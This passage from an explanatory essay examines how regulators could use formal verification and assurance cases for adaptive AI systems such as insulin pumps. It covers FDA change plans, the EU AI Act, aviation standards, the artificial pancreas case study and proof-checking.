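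Most makers of AI-enabled devices don't yet use these plans, according to a study of 2023 to 2025 described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers call this a "missed opportunity". FDA issued its first final guidance on such plans for AI only in December 2024, so makers had little time to act on it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), however, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

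That documentation must also describe the technical solutions that keep the system compliant as it changes. The Act doesn't require a proof here, but a proved range of settings would be a good way to meet this requirement. It would also make "fixed in advance" more definite, because a region of weights has exact boundaries. A provider who writes only that training may change the weights has fixed hardly anything.

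Article 15 requires high-risk systems to stay accurate and robust throughout their lifecycle. For systems that keep learning, it also requires eliminating or reducing, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop.

An insulin pump could easily get into a feedback loop. Suppose it gives a unit of insulin every evening, which lowers the wearer's glucose by 40 mg/dL. She feels a low coming on and eats a snack that raises her glucose by 20, but she doesn't record it. The pump measures a fall of only 20, so it underestimates the insulin's effect and raises the dose. The larger doses lead to larger snacks, which make the next estimate even worse.

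Limits on T and c restrict the harm a wrong estimate can do, though they don't correct it. However wrong the pump's estimate of the wearer is, its settings can't go past T = 160 and c = 1.6. The proof shows that her glucose will still stay at 72 or above on an evening when she skips the snack, if she meets the proof's assumptions. This would be useful evidence under Article 15, but the provider would still have to look for the cause of the error, for example by asking about snacks.

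The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. They were originally due in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

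The later date applies to regulated products. The 2024 Act included medical devices among the products to which its high-risk duties apply directly, and an automated insulin pump would be high-risk because an outside body has to assess it. But in December 2025, as part of a separate reform of the device rules, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to another list in the Act. For products on that list, most of the high-risk duties can take effect only through rules for the sector. If that proposal becomes law, Articles 15 and 43(4) will no longer bind a pump maker directly.

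An ordinary mail assistant isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so neither article applies to it. That could change if an employer used it to screen job applicants.

### Where formal methods already count

Aviation has accepted proofs the longest. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has had a supplement on formal methods since 2011. The supplement, DO-333, lets engineers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and the engineers must justify every assumption. For some of its flight software, Airbus has used proofs instead of unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately.

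Under DO-333, a proof can't replace all testing. Engineers still have to run the finished program on the flight computer, which partly answers Fetzer's objection that a proof can't guarantee what a machine does. The supplement also fits ordinary code much better than neural networks, because DO-178C calls for engineers to trace code back to requirements, and individual weights in a network don't have their own requirements.

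ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to choose and apply formal methods to prove that neural networks are robust. It doesn't set a pass mark or specify which changes to the input matter for a given product, so a pump maker could follow it and still prove something of no use to the person wearing the pump.

ForMuLA, a 2023 report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Collins Aerospace, went further towards a real application. It examined a neural network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing from sensor data. The properties included robustness and a form of monotonicity, under which growing signs of wear shouldn't raise the estimate. Collins also supplied the remaining-life networks in the verification competition described earlier.

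ForMuLA treats formal methods as a possible source of evidence for the agency's guidance on machine learning. But it is a research report, and a manufacturer can't get a product certified by citing it. The network it studies also doesn't keep learning once in service.

### An assurance case for an artificial pancreas

A regulator has to combine proofs with tests, clinical data and expert opinion. An assurance case combines them in a written, structured argument that a claim about a system is true in a given environment. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each of which should be supported by evidence. The FDA has suggested that makers include such cases in their applications.

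Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, published one for an artificial pancreas, an insulin pump that works automatically from glucose readings. Their controller has two parts. A neural network predicts glucose for the next 30 minutes, and a separate algorithm uses the predictions to choose the dose. The case concentrates on the network:

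| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The dosing algorithm is safe if the predictions are accurate | Left for separate assessment |
| The predictions are accurate on average | A typical error of 3.03 mg/dL on test data, against a limit of 12 |
| The predictions respect how the body works | Formal verification |
| The formulas express the medical requirements | The researchers' judgement |
| The training data are sufficient | Simulated data, checked against a list of requirements |
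| The network works safely inside the finished device | Left for later work |

The formal proof supports only the third claim. Bagheri and colleagues wrote eight requirements about the body, including that insulin lowers glucose and that meals affect it. They couldn't check the one about exercise because they had no exercise data. The first network, a tiny one with about 420 parameters, easily passed the accuracy test but failed every remaining requirement when they checked it over the full range of the data.

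They then narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error. Of the eight checks they list, the small network passed five and a larger one, with about 13,400 parameters, passed seven. The two networks' results differed on half the checks, so a proof about one version would have been a poor guide to the other. One proof for the larger network took 16 days, which is too slow for weekly updates.

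The successful proofs are also much weaker than the third claim suggests. None covers glucose readings below 109, so they don't apply when glucose is already low. One check for "insulin lowers glucose" starts with readings between 211 and 220, adds a large dose, and requires the predicted glucose to be at most 230. A network that predicted a rise from 211 to 229 would pass.

The fourth claim has problems that no verifier could detect. Two different requirements, one about the delay before insulin works and one about when its concentration peaks, have the same formula, although Bagheri and colleagues justify the claim by saying that the requirements and formulas correspond exactly. One requirement for the whole controller is that it "infuses additional insulin while the blood glucose level is below a target level". This is probably a wording error, but taken literally it is dangerous, and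 a correct proof that a pump did this would be evidence against approving the pump.

The data have gaps too. They come from a simulator with 30 virtual patients, and Bagheri and colleagues removed ten whose records contained negative glucose values. Only 0.11% of the remaining readings are low, or about 21 hours in 800 days. The researchers acknowledge that the data are unbalanced but still count their requirement for patients with frequent lows as met, which seems generous.

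They call these results preliminary and publish the failures. They also lay out the argument claim by claim, so a reader can find its weak points. A regulator could look for weak points in a maker's case the same way, and would probably find a case laid out like this more useful than a certificate that reads "formally verified".

They leave open how to maintain such a case when the network keeps learning. A proof about a whole region of weights would help, because the third claim could then stay the same after each update. The claim about data would still need regular review, because a wearer's new records may be of a kind the original data didn't contain.

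### What regulators would have to write

Fisher and colleagues give regulators much of the work. Existing standards are written for people to interpret using common sense. For verification, regulators would have to state exactly which rules a system must obey, what overall behaviour they expect and what must never happen.

A specification would also have to set a minimum for what the system does. An air traffic system could avoid every collision by grounding all the planes, so its specification must require a minimum amount of traffic. An insulin pump's specification would similarly require it to bring high glucose down within a stated time.

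The roadmap divides a system's decisions into three layers and suggests different evidence for each:

- The *Reactions Layer* handles direct control, such as delivering a dose or calling a tool.
- The *Rules Layer* applies explicit rules in normal situations.
- The *Principles Layer* decides what to do in unexpected situations, including when to break a rule.

For a personal assistant, Fisher and colleagues consider checks at run time the most suitable way to prevent unsafe behaviour. Software could block payments above a limit and stop dangerous sequences of commands to home devices. They suggest reporting calls to unknown numbers to the user at once rather than simply blocking them, because one might be an emergency call. They also think an assistant should be allowed to override privacy rules if its user seems to be unconscious, so a proof that it never shares health data would prove the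 wrong property.

One suggested way to find properties worth proving is to look at how people are licensed for the same job. A pilot's exam contains useful requirements, but it leaves out what any pilot would notice anyway, such as a missing wing. Likewise, a nursing exam wouldn't test whether a nurse would notice a patient vomiting, so it would omit a requirement that matters for a pump, which has no sensor for it.

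FDA is now considering something similar for medical devices that use generative AI, and has asked for comments on a discussion paper (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that, in the paper's view, nobody can test every input such a device might receive. The paper explores an approach modelled on how clinicians are trained and licensed. A device would first take non-clinical tests of its knowledge, safety and communication. The maker would then have to show that the device works under real or realistic clinical conditions. The paper doesn't commit FDA to this approach.

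Such exams are a sensible response to systems whose text nobody can verify, but Fisher and colleagues had already pointed out a weakness in them. A written exam works for people because they can't memorise everything and have to reason, whereas software may have memorised the answers. Regulators would therefore need fresh questions and realistic scenarios. They could also still ask for proofs about the ordinary code around the model, such as a gateway that limits which records the model can open.

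### When the verifier is wrong

A regulator who relies on a proof also relies on the program that produced it. Anyone can check a counterexample the verifier finds by running the policy on that input, but a report that no counterexample exists can't be checked this way and could be the result of a bug.

This is why it helps if a verifier writes out a proof that a simpler program can check. For the small network from earlier, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with a limit of 1.5, the proof could consist of the same two linear bounds. The checker only has to confirm both bounds and add them, and their sum contradicts the assumption that some output is above 1.5.

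For a larger network, the verifier also supplies a number for each inequality, and the checker multiplies each inequality by its number before adding them up. A theorem called Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable numbers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. If the verifier split the problem into cases, it supplies a contradiction for each case, and the checker also confirms that no case is missing.

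In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended Marabou, one of the verifiers that Bagheri's group used, to produce checkable proofs. On networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, it produced them in almost all cases and took little extra time.

Rounding causes two further problems, and a proof checker solves only one of them. Computers typically keep about 16 significant digits, so they calculate (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ as 0, losing the 1, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 as 1. A verifier that rounds can therefore calculate a bound slightly too low and approve an unsafe policy. A checker that uses exact fractions will catch this error.

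But it can't catch rounding in the device itself, which Szász and colleagues exploited. Fisher and colleagues list trust in verification tools as an open challenge. The maker could leave a margin for rounding in the proof. Alternatively, the pump could calculate in whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order as long as no total gets too large for the chip. A small dosing network could probably do this without losing much accuracy.

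### Skills, easy proofs and cost

Critics can also object that few regulators know formal methods. Checking a proof takes little skill if a program does it, and an agency can hire outside specialists for the rest, as it does in other technical fields. Judging the specification is harder to delegate, because it takes someone who understands both insulin and logic to notice that two medical requirements have the same formula. An agency without such people should probably give a proof little weight, since it can't tell whether the proved property is important.

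Another objection is that makers will prove whatever is easiest. This can happen without any wish to mislead. In the artificial pancreas case, the researchers changed the ranges until some proofs succeeded, which is reasonable in research but would be a poor way to get a product approved. A regulator could require the maker to register its properties and ranges before running the verifier, and to report every failure and timeout. It could also set some properties itself, including one that a pump giving no insulin would fail. Tests would still have to cover what nobody can prove, such as whether an alarm wakes the wearer.

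Cost is a problem mainly for small developers. Specialist staff cost much more than software and hardware, which needn't be expensive. Marabou is free, and Bagheri and colleagues used an ordinary desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. If regulators made proofs compulsory, a small company might sell a pump that doesn't adapt, and the people wearing it would lose the benefits of adaptation.

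Regulators could instead make proofs optional and reward makers that provide them, for example by allowing a wider range of settings in their change control plans. Large companies would still have an advantage, because they could afford the proofs and update their products sooner. Regulators could reduce that advantage by publishing standard properties and patient models for everyone to use. They could also accept one proof for a shared component, such as a dose limiter that any company could build into its pump. Each company would then only have to show that it had installed the limiter correctly and that its wearers met the proof's assumptions.
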